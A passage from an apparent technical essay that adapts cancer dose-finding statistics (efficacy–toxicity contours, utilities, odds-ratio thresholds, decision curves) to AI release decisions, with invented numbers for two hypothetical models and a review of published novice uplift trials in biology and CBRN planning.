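| 2 | Rises faster | 0.111 | 0.194 |

Model B, with a benefit of 0.85 and a harm of 0.17, would pass at p = 2 and fail at the other three values. But p = 2 can't be right for this developer, because it would make a model that leaves benefit at 0.50 and raises harm to 0.11 equivalent to having no model.

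### Scoring models A and B

For the developer's third answer, (0.70, 0.12), x is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 and y is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. The sum 0.5^p + 0.6^p is 1.10 at p = 1 and about 0.98 at p = 1.2. It equals 1 at p ≈ 1.16.

| | Benefit, harm | Shortfall ÷ 0.60 | Harm ÷ 0.20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.50, 0.048) | 0.833 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Model A | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.333 | 0.50 | +0.24 |
| Model B | (0.85, 0.17) | 0.250 | 0.85 | −0.02 |

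The contour passes through the baseline, so a positive score means the developer prefers release to withholding. Model A passes easily because its benefit is 0.80 and the developer requires only 0.64 at a harm of 0.10. Model B narrowly fails because its benefit is slightly below the 0.87 or so required at a harm of 0.17.

Model B's score of −0.02 is so close to zero that changing one hypothetical answer by one percentage point would reverse the decision. Suppose the developer had said 0.21 instead of 0.20 when asked how much harm would be acceptable if benefit were certain. A contour through that point, the baseline and (0.40, 0) would give model B a score just above zero. It would also put the acceptable harm at a benefit of 0.70 at 0.123, well inside the range of 0.10 to 0.15 that the developer's clear answers established. Model A does not have this problem, because it would pass under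 any rising contour through (0.70, 0.12).

The scores also only rank the options. A score of 0.24 means that, on the graph, the model is 24% closer to the ideal point than the zero contour is, measured along the straight line from the ideal point through the model. It doesn't mean that the developer likes the model twelve times as much as one that scores 0.02.

### From doses to AI models

In a dose-finding trial, the zero contour has no special meaning. Thall and colleagues stress that a dose with a negative score is less desirable than a dose on the contour, but not necessarily undesirable. In a release decision, however, the sign of the score determines the outcome, so the zero contour has to pass through the baseline. Cancer researchers also compare new options with existing ones. Thall and Cheng (1999), in *Treatment Comparisons Based on Two-Dimensional Safety and Efficacy Alternatives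 in Oncology Trials*, ask how much increase in adverse events is acceptable for a given gain in efficacy over a standard treatment.

The invented numbers fit the baseline because they were chosen to. Real answers might not, since the three answers determine all three adjustable quantities in the formula (b₁, h₂ and p), leaving none to adjust to fit the baseline. If the developer's third answer had been (0.70, 0.13), p would be about 1.26. Model B would then score +0.01 and the baseline +0.03, so withholding model B would still be better even though its score is above zero. The simplest remedy is to compare each model's score with the baseline's score instead of with zero.

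Another remedy is to use the baseline as one of the three points and drop (0.40, 0), which no release decision could bring about. The developer would then solve for b₁ along with p. Cook does something similar for trials in which a patient can't have both efficacy and toxicity. In those trials, efficacy can't be certain if toxicity has any chance of occurring, so Cook calculates h₂ from the other answers and treats it as a mathematical quantity without a real-world meaning.

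Model releases also differ from cancer trials in who bears the harm. In a cancer trial, the physician weighs a patient's risk of toxicity against the same patient's chance of remission, and Thall and colleagues point out that patients join in the hope of a response. When a developer releases a model, legitimate users get the benefit, while the victims of an attack may never have heard of the model. The developer's exchange rate is therefore a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, so it matters more whose answers are used to set it.

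If 100 patients receive a treatment at (0.60, 0.40), about 60 respond and about 40 suffer toxicity. In the AI example, benefit and harm are rates in two separate groups. If the number of novices doubles, the expected harm therefore doubles, but model A stays at the same point on the graph. This means a contour is valid only for the numbers of attempts that the panel assumed. A developer that elicits a contour for interface access can't reuse it for open weights if it expects open weights to attract more attackers.

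Another difference is that statisticians may change the contour a physician gives them. MD Anderson, the cancer centre that distributes the EffTox software, warns that the trial design is very sensitive to the contour and tells statisticians to adjust one that is too flat. Its example is a trial in advanced prostate cancer. The original pairs of efficacy and toxicity probabilities were (0.50, 0), (0.70, 0.10) and (1, 0.30), and the design based on them failed to move to higher doses that were more effective and acceptably safe. The corrected pairs were (0.50, 0), (0.70, 0.25) and (1, 0.65), which more than doubled the acceptable probability of toxicity when efficacy is certain.

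Statisticians can defend changing a contour this way because they want to find good doses and can simulate thousands of trials to see whether a contour helps. Changing a developer's contour in the same way would change the release decision itself, and no simulation could show that the new contour was better. If a contour leads to verdicts that look wrong, the developer should go back to the panel.

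### Limits on each axis

In EffTox, the physician also sets a minimum efficacy and a maximum toxicity. A dose must meet both limits, which Thall and colleagues call "gatekeepers", before the contours can rank it. The limits vary a great deal with the disease, as the table shows for trials planned by Thall and Cook, Thall and colleagues, MD Anderson (after the correction), and Hall and colleagues at Leeds.

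| Trial | Minimum efficacy | Maximum toxicity | Equally desirable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.45, 0), (0.55, 0.10), (0.84, 0.16) |
| Graft-versus-host disease | 0.20 | 0.40 | (0.15, 0), (0.25, 0.30), (1, 0.60) |
| Leukaemia | 0.20 | 0.50 | (0.20, 0), (0.60, 0.40), (1, 0.50) |
| Prostate cancer | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.50, 0), (0.70, 0.25), (1, 0.65) |
| Myeloma (Leeds) | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.40, 0), (0.60, 0.40), (1, 0.50) |

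One reason for the limits is that some dose always ranks highest, even if every dose is bad. Thall and colleagues simulated a leukaemia trial in which the highest-ranked dose had an efficacy of 5% and a toxicity of 40%. It scored −0.52, and the other doses scored lower. Because of the limits, 68% of the simulated trials stopped without recommending any dose. Release decisions have less need for such limits, since withholding the model is always an option with its own score.

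The other reason also applies to AI models. A contour can allow a very high level of harm if the benefit is high enough, and a physician may not accept that. Hall and colleagues simulated replacing the separate limits with a single contour. In one scenario, a dose with 90% efficacy counted as acceptable despite a toxicity of 51%, above the separate limit of 40%. A developer could likewise add a fixed harm limit, such as 0.15, to its contour. Model B would then fail whatever its benefit, so small changes to the contour would no longer affect its result.

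Such a limit has to be consistent with the indifference points. In all five trials in the table, the end points of the contour lie on or beyond the limits. For example, the physicians planning the graft-versus-host trial treated (1, 0.60) as equal to the other pairs, although the toxicity limit of 0.40 would rule it out. This matters little when the contour only ranks the doses that pass. But a developer can't consistently say that releasing a model with a harm of 0.20 and certain benefit is as good as withholding it, and also that no model with a harm above 0.15 may be released. With that limit, the interviewer should ask how much benefit the developer requires at a harm of 0.15 and skip higher levels of harm.

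EffTox applies its limits leniently. In the leukaemia trial, a dose was unacceptable only if the data made it more than 90% likely that toxicity exceeded 50%, or more than 90% likely that efficacy was below 20%. Thall and colleagues explain that a stricter rule, requiring high confidence that a dose was safe and effective, would quickly rule out nearly every dose because the trial has so few patients at the start. The trial can also correct a mistake after the next three patients. A developer can't correct a mistaken release of open weights, so it has good reason to reverse the burden of proof by requiring strong evidence that harm is below the limit.

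### What went wrong in Leeds

The myeloma trial in the table shows how a contour can fit a team's answers and still misrepresent its preferences. Its contour is the one mentioned earlier, on which the clinical team strongly preferred the points with higher efficacy. The Leeds researchers wanted to test four doses of a new treatment alongside standard therapies. When they simulated the trial with EffTox, the design tended to get stuck at low doses even in scenarios where the two highest doses were best.

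In Cook's formula, the team's answers of (0.40, 0), (0.60, 0.40) and (1, 0.50) give p ≈ 2.27, so the contours are nearly flat at the high-efficacy end when toxicity is on the vertical axis, as in the researchers' graphs. For example, the contour with a score of 0.30 runs through (0.60, 0.13), (0.80, 0.32) and (1, 0.35). Between the last two points, a rise in efficacy from 80% to 100% offsets only 3 more percentage points of toxicity. Clinicians would understandably disagree with that trade-off.

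But they had never been asked about those points. Two of their three answers were outside the limits, and the third was on the edge. The doses the trial might choose lay in a different part of the graph, where the contours came entirely from the formula. Hall and colleagues note that they could have reworded the questions to put the elicited contour inside the limits, and that this would have made the contours steeper.

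The team's answers could not have revealed the problem either. Three answers determine three quantities, so the fit is perfect even if the formula is wrong for that person. Testing the curve requires at least one more answer. In the invented example, the baseline is the extra point. It lies on the contour that the other three points determine, which is some evidence for the shape between them.

For a choice between releasing and withholding one model, only the contour through the baseline matters, and the developer can ask about several points along it. The other contours matter when more than one option is better than withholding. Suppose vetted access to model A would give (0.65, 0.06). Its score would be +0.19, so the formula ranks it below public access, which scores +0.24. But the developer never compared two options that are both better than withholding. The ranking comes from Cook's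 assumption that all contours have the same shape, and the interviewer should check it by asking the developer to choose between vetted and public access.

### Utilities instead of contours

A different approach starts with what can happen to one patient. There are four possible outcomes: efficacy alone, toxicity alone, both, or neither. Clinicians give the best outcome, efficacy alone, a utility of 1 and the worst, toxicity alone, a utility of 0, and then place the other two in between. The statisticians calculate the expected utility of each dose and choose the highest. If efficacy and toxicity are independent, the expected utility is

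b(1 − h) + u_both · bh + u_neither · (1 − b)(1 − h).

To use this for AI models, a developer could imagine one attempt by a legitimate user and one independent attempt by a novice. Suppose it assigns a utility of 0.1 to both succeeding and 0.7 to neither succeeding. The baseline then has an expected utility of 0.812, model A 0.854 and model B 0.807. As before, model A passes and model B narrowly fails. Model B would pass if the utility of both succeeding were 0.2. The method needs no separate step to anchor the scale, because the developer calculates the utility of withholding in the same way.

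The Leeds researchers also tried this method, with a utility of 0.5 for efficacy and toxicity together and 0.3 for neither. Those utilities make a 0.60 probability of efficacy with a 0.30 probability of toxicity about as good as 0.82 with 0.60, which helps to explain why the clinical team preferred the less toxic side of these contours. So this method gave too little weight to toxicity when it was high, whereas the earlier one gave efficacy too little weight inside the limits.

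Hall and colleagues think that both methods fail because they ignore reference points. A clinician may care a great deal whether a dose is better or worse than standard care, and less about equal changes further away. In their alternative, efficacy has a utility function u_E(b) and toxicity has a utility function u_T(h), each running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Each function is steepest near a reference point, and a shortfall from that point counts for more than a gain of the same size. In their simulations the reference points are 50% efficacy, which is what standard care achieves, and 35% toxicity, and losses count twice as much as gains. The two functions combine as

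u(b, h) = k_E u_E(b) + k_T u_T(h) + (1 − k_E − k_T) u_E(b) u_T(h),

where k_E is the utility of certain efficacy with certain toxicity and k_T the utility of neither. If u_E and u_T are straight lines, this reduces to the four-outcome formula above. The curved versions come from the lottery questions described earlier, so they also reflect how the clinician feels about uncertainty. The four-outcome method can't do this. For a fixed toxicity, it always treats a certain 75% efficacy as equal to an even chance of 50% or 100%.

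In simulated trials with 45 patients, the new method often found the best dose more reliably. In one scenario, the best dose had 75% efficacy and 23% toxicity, and the new method chose it 55% of the time, compared with 29% for the four-outcome method. That gap overstates the new method's advantage, because the four-outcome method gave the best dose a utility of 0.65 and the next dose up 0.64, and so barely distinguished between them. In another scenario, where efficacy hardly changed with dose, the four-outcome method chose the best dose more often, 39% of the time compared with 31%.

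Reference points suit release decisions because the baseline is an obvious choice for both benefit and harm. The proposed shape for losses is less suitable. Hall and colleagues suggest that each further percentage point of toxicity beyond the reference should matter less than the one before. A developer may feel the opposite about attacks, and would then need a function that gets steeper as harm grows. The formula can produce one, but the developer's answers to the lottery questions would have to support it. Hall and colleagues mention a preliminary interview in which a clinician understood the questions and answered them in a reasonable time. They have not yet shown whether the resulting contours match clinicians' preferences, which both earlier methods failed to do in Leeds.

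## Odds-ratio thresholds

Drawing Cook's contour takes at least three answers. An odds ratio gives a simpler rule, because one indifference point is enough to set a limit and each model has a single number to compare with it. However, at least three different calculations are called odds ratios, and a limit that makes sense for one is meaningless for the others.

| Calculation | Odds on top | Odds underneath | Original use |
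|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-to-benefit ratio | Harm | Benefit | Choosing doses of cancer drugs |
| Uplift ratio, one for each task | Success with the model | Success without it | Randomised trials |
| Chance ratio | An effect is beneficial | The same effect is harmful | Sports science |

### The harm-to-benefit ratio

Yin, Li and Ji (2006), in *Bayesian Dose-Finding in Phase I/II Clinical Trials*, rank doses by dividing the odds of toxicity by the odds of efficacy. With h for toxicity and b for efficacy, their ratio is

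ω = [h/(1 − h)] / [b/(1 − b)].

A smaller ω is better. On a plot with efficacy on the horizontal axis and toxicity on the vertical axis, a horizontal and a vertical line through the point for a dose divide the unit square into four rectangles. ω is the area of the lower-right rectangle divided by the area of the upper-left one. As a dose approaches the corner where efficacy is certain and toxicity impossible, the area of the lower-right rectangle approaches zero, and so does ω.

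Thall and Cook ask a physician for three equally good points. Yin and colleagues considered these points subjective, so their design uses no indifference points and sets no threshold for ω. The physician gives only a maximum toxicity and a minimum efficacy, and ω ranks the doses that meet both limits.

A developer needs a threshold to turn ω into a release rule, and one indifference point is enough to set it. The hypothetical developer judged (0.70, 0.12) exactly as good as withholding the model, so the threshold is the value of ω at that point.

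| | Benefit, harm | Harm odds | Benefit odds | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference point | (0.70, 0.12) | 0.136 | 2.33 | 0.058 |
| Model A | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.111 | 4.00 | 0.028 |
| Model B | (0.85, 0.17) | 0.205 | 5.67 | 0.036 |
| Baseline | (0.50, 0.048) | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

Both models are well below 0.058, so both pass, although the fitted contour narrowly rejected model B.

Another problem is that a single threshold on ω can't fit both the indifference point and withholding, shown in the last row. The two are supposed to be equally good, but ω is 0.058 at the indifference point and 0.050 for withholding. With a threshold of 0.058, the developer could release a model that leaves legitimate users at 0.50 and raises the novices' success to 0.055. Lowering the threshold to 0.050 would prevent this, but it would also reduce the acceptable harm at a benefit of 0.70 from the developer's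 stated 0.12 to 0.105.

### Why the ratio needs a harm cap

Model B passes because odds rise steeply near certainty. When benefit rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its odds rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99, so a constant ω lets the odds of harm rise elevenfold too. The table compares the harm allowed by a constant ω of 0.058 with that allowed by the fitted contour.

| Benefit | Highest harm, constant ω | Highest harm, fitted contour |
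|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 0.70 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.85 | 0.249 | 0.165 |
| 0.95 | 0.526 | 0.190 |
| 0.99 | 0.853 | 0.199 |

At a benefit of 0.99, the developer could release a model even if novices using it succeeded at the harmful task 85% of the time. As benefit approaches 1, the rule allows any success rate on the harmful task below 100%.

The exchange rate shows the same thing. Along a curve of constant ω, it is

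db/dh = b(1 − b) / [h(1 − h)].

Under an odds-ratio threshold, offsetting one percentage point of extra harm takes about 4.8 percentage points of extra benefit at a benefit of 0.50, 2.0 at 0.70 and 0.08 at 0.99. The exchange rate implied by the developer's own answers instead rose from 2.1 to 3.8 as harm grew.

Yin and colleagues' simulations show how much their design depends on its limits. In one scenario for a breast cancer trial, three doses had toxicities of 35%, 45% and 55% and efficacies of 10%, 40% and 70%. The most toxic dose had the lowest ω, at 0.52, so it ranked best. But all three doses exceeded the trial's toxicity limit of 25%, and 98% of the simulated trials ended with no dose selected. In another scenario, toxicity equalled efficacy at every dose, rising from 15% at the lowest dose to 55% at the highest. All five doses therefore had an ω of 1, so the ratio could not rank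 them.

A developer who uses ω therefore needs a fixed harm limit as well. Model A passes with a cap of either 0.15 or 0.20, but model B passes only with the cap of 0.20, which is the harm this developer would accept if benefit were certain. The 0.15 cap is stricter than the ω threshold for every model with a benefit above about 0.75, and the 0.20 cap is stricter for every model with a benefit above about 0.81, so the developer should choose the cap at least as carefully as the indifference point.

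### Uplift ratios

Uplift ratios are the odds ratios relative to baseline given at the start of the example. Model A's ratios are 4.0 for the beneficial task and 2.2 for the harmful one, and model B's are 5.7 and 4.1. To use them, the developer needs a rule for comparing the two tasks.

The simplest rule divides the harmful ratio by the beneficial one. The result is 0.55 for model A, 0.72 for model B and 1.16 for the indifference point, so both models pass again. This result equals a model's ω divided by the baseline's ω, so the two rules always give the same verdict as long as the baseline stays the same.

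ω and the uplift ratio can lead to different conclusions when the baseline changes. If new tools from other companies raised the novices' baseline from 0.048 to 0.08, model A's ω would still be 0.028, but its harmful uplift ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.3. Uplift ratios measure only what the model adds, which is what a release decision needs, provided that the developer guards against baselines that rise gradually with each release.

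A developer can also compare logarithms. The rule is then

ln(harmful uplift ratio) ≤ k × ln(beneficial uplift ratio),

and the indifference point gives k = ln 2.70 / ln 2.33, or about 1.17. This curve always passes through the baseline, where both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0, so a model that helps only the novices can't pass. Model A scores 0.57 and model B 0.81, both below 1.17. However, the rule is even more permissive near certainty. At a benefit of 0.99 it allows a harm of about 0.92, so it needs a cap too.

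### The chance ratio in sports science

Sports scientists often have to decide whether a training method works after testing it on a dozen athletes. Will Hopkins and Alan Batterham developed a statistical method for such decisions called magnitude-based decisions, formerly magnitude-based inference. It uses the chance that the training's true average effect is large enough to be beneficial and the chance that it is large enough in the other direction to be harmful. By default, a coach should use the training only if the chance of benefit is above 25% and the risk of harm is below 0.5%.

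Hopkins (2007), in *A Spreadsheet for Deriving a Confidence Interval, Mechanistic Inference and Clinical Inference*, suggested that the acceptable risk might rise with the chance of benefit. An athlete would probably run a 2% risk of harm for an 85% chance of benefit, for instance. Hopkins proposed keeping the ratio of the two odds constant, at about 50. The later figure is 66, which Hopkins (2020), in *Magnitude-Based Decisions as Hypothesis Tests*, derives from the two default limits:

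(0.25/0.75) / (0.005/0.995) ≈ 66.

Hopkins's slideshow *Making Inferences* gives the example of an effect with a 76% chance of benefit and a 3% risk of harm. The odds ratio is about 102, so the effect counts as clearly useful even though the risk of harm is six times the usual limit.

The two default limits serve as an indifference point here, but they didn't come from interviews. Hopkins chose them partly because they lead to about the same sample size as another version of the method.

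A developer can't apply the figure of 66 to success rates. Model A's benefit of 0.80 is the share of legitimate users who succeed, whereas an 80% chance of benefit is how sure researchers are that an effect is worthwhile. If the developer divided benefit odds by harm odds anyway, it would get 36 for model A and 28 for model B and reject both for falling below 66, even though both exceed 17, the ratio at its own indifference point.

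The slideshow also defines harm differently, as the opposite of benefit, excluding side effects, so a training method is harmful if it makes athletes slower. By that definition, misuse of an AI model is a side effect. A developer would first have to use an exchange rate to combine benefit and harm into a net effect, and then calculate the chances that this net effect is good or bad. If the chance of a net benefit is 90% and the risk of a net harm is 3%, the odds ratio is about 290 and the model passes. If the chance of a net benefit is only 50% and the risk of a net harm is still 3%, the ratio is about 32 and the model fails.

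The chance ratio has a built-in ceiling on the risk of harm. One effect can't be both beneficial and harmful, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%, and a limit of 66 never allows a risk of harm above about 11%. The harm-to-benefit ratio has no such ceiling, because legitimate users and novices are separate groups and both can succeed nearly every time.

### The dispute over magnitude-based decisions

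Statisticians have criticised how the method calculates its chances of benefit and harm. Welsh and Knight (2015), in *Magnitude-Based Inference*, concluded that these chances are either p-values for two unusual tests or approximate Bayesian calculations. They advised researchers to use confidence intervals or a fully Bayesian analysis instead. Sainani (2018), in *The Problem with "Magnitude-based Inference"*, reran simulation code from the method's proponents. Nevill, Williams and colleagues (2018) report in *Can we trust "Magnitude-based inference"?* that Sainani found two to six times as many false positives as with traditional tests, depending on the sample size and the thresholds for benefit and harm.

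*Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference" in sports science* (Lohse, Sainani and colleagues, 2020) then examined 232 papers that had used the method. Studies that compared groups had a median of 10 people per group. With 8 to 15 people per group and no true effect, researchers would wrongly call an effect at least "likely" in 12% to 22% of studies and at least "possible" in 22% to 45%, compared with the usual 5% for a conventional test. Only nine of the papers reported the odds-ratio version, so these figures mainly concern the rest of the method. But Hopkins concedes in his 2020 article that false positives are even more common with the odds ratio, and that its users lose control over the risk of adopting something harmful.

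The journal *Medicine and Science in Sports and Exercise* stopped accepting papers that used the method. In response, Hopkins and Batterham's *Advice on the Use of MBI* (2018) recommended describing it as a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible before the data come in. In a longer defence, they called Sainani's error rates erroneous. Comments collected in Sportscience's *Index of Post-Publication Peer-Review Comments on The Vindication of Magnitude-Based Inference* were mixed. Roderick Little considered the method a special case of "calibrated Bayes", while Daniël Lakens wanted a more formal footing. Sainani, Lohse and colleagues (2019) rejected the Bayesian defence in a letter titled *Magnitude-based inference is not Bayesian and is not a valid method of inference*. *Sports Metaresearch* (2025) still cited the method as an example of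 flawed statistics.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Hopkins argues that researchers who call a trivial effect "possibly" or "likely" substantial have made no error, because they have not ruled out that it is trivial. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't match how researchers use the words. Lohse and colleagues found that 38% of the papers treated "possible" effects as findings and another 43% required only "likely" ones. A developer that releases a model has acted on its conclusion, however cautious the wording. Hopkins does count acting on a trivial effect as an error in practical decisions of this kind, and gives a rate of up to 17% when the true effect is zero.

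Hopkins has since developed a different approach. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (Hopkins, 2025) multiplies the probability of each size of effect by a number of points and adds up the results. By default, harms count five times as much as benefits, and at least seven times as much if they would be catastrophic and irreversible. Hopkins has not tested the framework empirically and excludes decisions in which no benefit could make up for a possible catastrophe. The safest course for a developer is to follow Welsh and Knight's advice on calculating the chances and to limit the chance of harm separately, whatever the ratio.

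### Threshold odds in decision curve analysis

Doctors use decision curve analysis to judge whether a model that predicts disease is worth using. It also involves odds, but here they are the exchange rate itself. As Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, a doctor starts from the probability of disease, t, at which treating a patient and not treating them are equally good. At that probability, the expected gain from treating someone who has the disease equals the expected loss from treating someone who does not:

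t × gain = (1 − t) × loss, and therefore loss/gain = t/(1 − t).

With t = 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The net benefit of a prediction model tested on n patients is

(true positives)/n − [t/(1 − t)] × (false positives)/n.

Suppose a model tested on 1,000 people correctly identifies 60 who have the disease and wrongly flags 90 who do not. At t = 0.1, its net benefit is 0.06 − 0.09/9 = 0.05, which is as good as finding 50 patients with no false alarms.

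A developer can apply the same arithmetic to a release. Between the baseline and (0.70, 0.12), the invented developer's exchange rate was about 2.8. Subtracting 2.8 times the harmful uplift from the beneficial uplift gives about +0.15 for model A and +0.01 for model B. Model B just passes here but just failed on the curved contour, because the contour reflected this developer's demand for more benefit per unit of harm as harm grows. Both methods put model B close to the threshold, whereas it passed easily under the harm-to-benefit ratio.

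A constant exchange rate also limits harm without a separate cap. Benefit can rise by at most 0.50 from the baseline. At 2.8 to 1, that offsets at most 0.18 of extra harm, so no model with harm above about 0.23 can pass.

Net benefit also depends on how many people are in each group. If twice as many healthy people take the test, the false alarms and their penalty both double. A developer could similarly weight each uplift by the expected number of attempts.

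Millard and colleagues warn that net benefits calculated with different thresholds are not comparable without further assumptions. So if panellists have different exchange rates, a developer can't simply average their net scores for a model.

### A limit on the log-odds of harm

Another use of odds ignores benefit altogether. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI system that estimates probabilities and has a guardrail that checks each answer before release. The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harmful event if the system gives the answer with its probability if the system abstains. It withholds the answer if

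ln(odds of harm if answered) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α.

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this limits an odds ratio. For example, an α of 0.7 blocks any answer that roughly doubles the odds of harm.

Bengio and colleagues apply the proposal to single answers, not to the release of whole models. If a developer used it for a release decision, with the results of the novices' test, the increase in log-odds would be 0.79 for model A and 1.40 for model B. The indifference point gives a limit of about 0.99, so model A passes and model B fails, as they do under the fitted contour. This agreement is a coincidence, because if model B had a benefit of 0.95, it would pass under the contour but still fail under the log-odds limit.

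Because small increases can add up, Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the total effect of all the system's answers. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise almost 150-fold, even though every answer would pass at α = 0.7. The same could happen with a series of model releases. Bengio and colleagues also assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, and say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. Withholding a model that defenders need more than attackers do could be such a case.

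### When an odds ratio helps and when it misleads

The main attraction of an odds ratio is that it can carry a result from one baseline to another. Model A multiplies the legitimate users' odds of success by 4, which takes them from 0.50 to 0.80. Applied to experts who already succeed with probability 0.90, the same ratio gives about 0.97. A ratio of probabilities can't do this, since multiplying 0.90 by 1.6 gives an impossible 1.44. (Whether the model really does multiply the experts' odds by 4 is a question for a trial.)

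The ratio misleads most when events are rare. In one of Yin and colleagues' scenarios, the lowest dose had 52% efficacy and 1% toxicity, and the next dose had 61% and 1.5%. On average, the higher dose would produce nine more responses and 0.5 more cases of toxicity per 100 patients. Most doctors would surely prefer it, but its ω is slightly worse (0.0097 compared with 0.0093) because the odds of toxicity are about 50% higher. The best dose in that scenario had 90% efficacy and 3% toxicity, but the design selected it in only 37.5% of simulated trials and selected the lowest dose in 22%.

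Hopkins defends relative measures for rare events in the 2025 article. A campaign that cuts the risk of sudden infant death from 0.04% to 0.02% halves the number of deaths, but the absolute change of 0.02 percentage points makes that achievement look trivial. The achievement is large because so many babies are born. The campaign prevents 200 deaths among a million births, and neither the ratio nor the percentage shows how many deaths are prevented without the number of births.

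A developer can therefore use an odds ratio to estimate a model's effect on a new group, but should convert the result into an expected number of events before judging it. If real attackers had a baseline success probability of 0.001 and model A multiplied their odds by 2.2, as it did for the novices, that probability would rise to about 0.0022. With 100 attempts a year, that is roughly one extra success every eight years, and the panel can say how much benefit would make up for it.

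## Measuring where a model stands

A developer can apply a contour or an odds-ratio threshold to a model only if they know the model's benefit and harm. The invented example supplies both numbers, but a real developer has to start from test scores, use them to estimate how often people succeed with the model, and then estimate what that success would lead to outside the test. Each step adds error, and for a model close to the contour, the total error can be larger than the distance to it.

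### Benchmarks and uplift trials

Most test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model attempts on its own, or from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Neither gives a point on the graph, because both axes measure how often people succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the model alone, people with the model, and people with ordinary tools such as search engines. The success rate of people with ordinary tools is the baseline, and the success rate of people with the model is the new level. Testing the model alone shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's work.

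Strong results at a computer don't guarantee strong results elsewhere. In two studies, novices used AI models from about mid-2025, with very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

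*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

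This result is only weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would probably have missed an effect like model A's, which multiplies the novices' odds by 2.2. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

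Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should not report such results as "no significant difference". They want researchers to name the smallest effect that would worry them, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the data rule it out. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase, which the laboratory trial rules out for the three core tasks. The invented developer needs a stricter test, because five times the baseline of 0.048 is 0.24, more harm than this developer would accept at any benefit. A better target comes from the developer's own contour, which shows that at a benefit of 0.80 the developer would accept a harm of about 0.151, roughly three times the baseline.

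Part of the laboratory result was due to bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, a step they did at a computer. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

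In a post for the evaluation organisation METR, one of the trial's co-authors puts its cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The co-author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open weights.

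### What uplift trials leave out

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and seven aimed to assess worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

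Several of the problems that the researchers described would make a trial understate harm:

- **Users improve.** A trial measures what people can do with a model now. A release decision also depends on what they will be able to do after a few years of practice.
- **Attackers have other routes.** Researchers have to pick a particular way of causing harm, and finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift elsewhere.
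- **Control groups cheat.** People who are supposed to work without AI can easily get it, which narrows the gap between the groups. In the laboratory trial, where the organisers blocked AI sites, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use.

Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different skills and motives. Companies may also update a model during a study. One interviewee saw a model start refusing far more requests, so early and late participants were in effect using different models.

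A trial can also overstate harm. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and put all the steps together. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, so a developer can't assume a safety margin will cover the error.

Some researchers ask people to write plans instead of testing them in a laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, another used only public tools, and a third wrote plans with public tools and then revised them with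 the model. This design measures how much the model helps people write a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, even though experts sometimes rated model-assisted plans in other domains as equal to expert instruction. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without adding much to what people could do with public tools. The grades measure only the quality of written plans, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when people try to carry out a plan.

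### Testing usefulness and risk together

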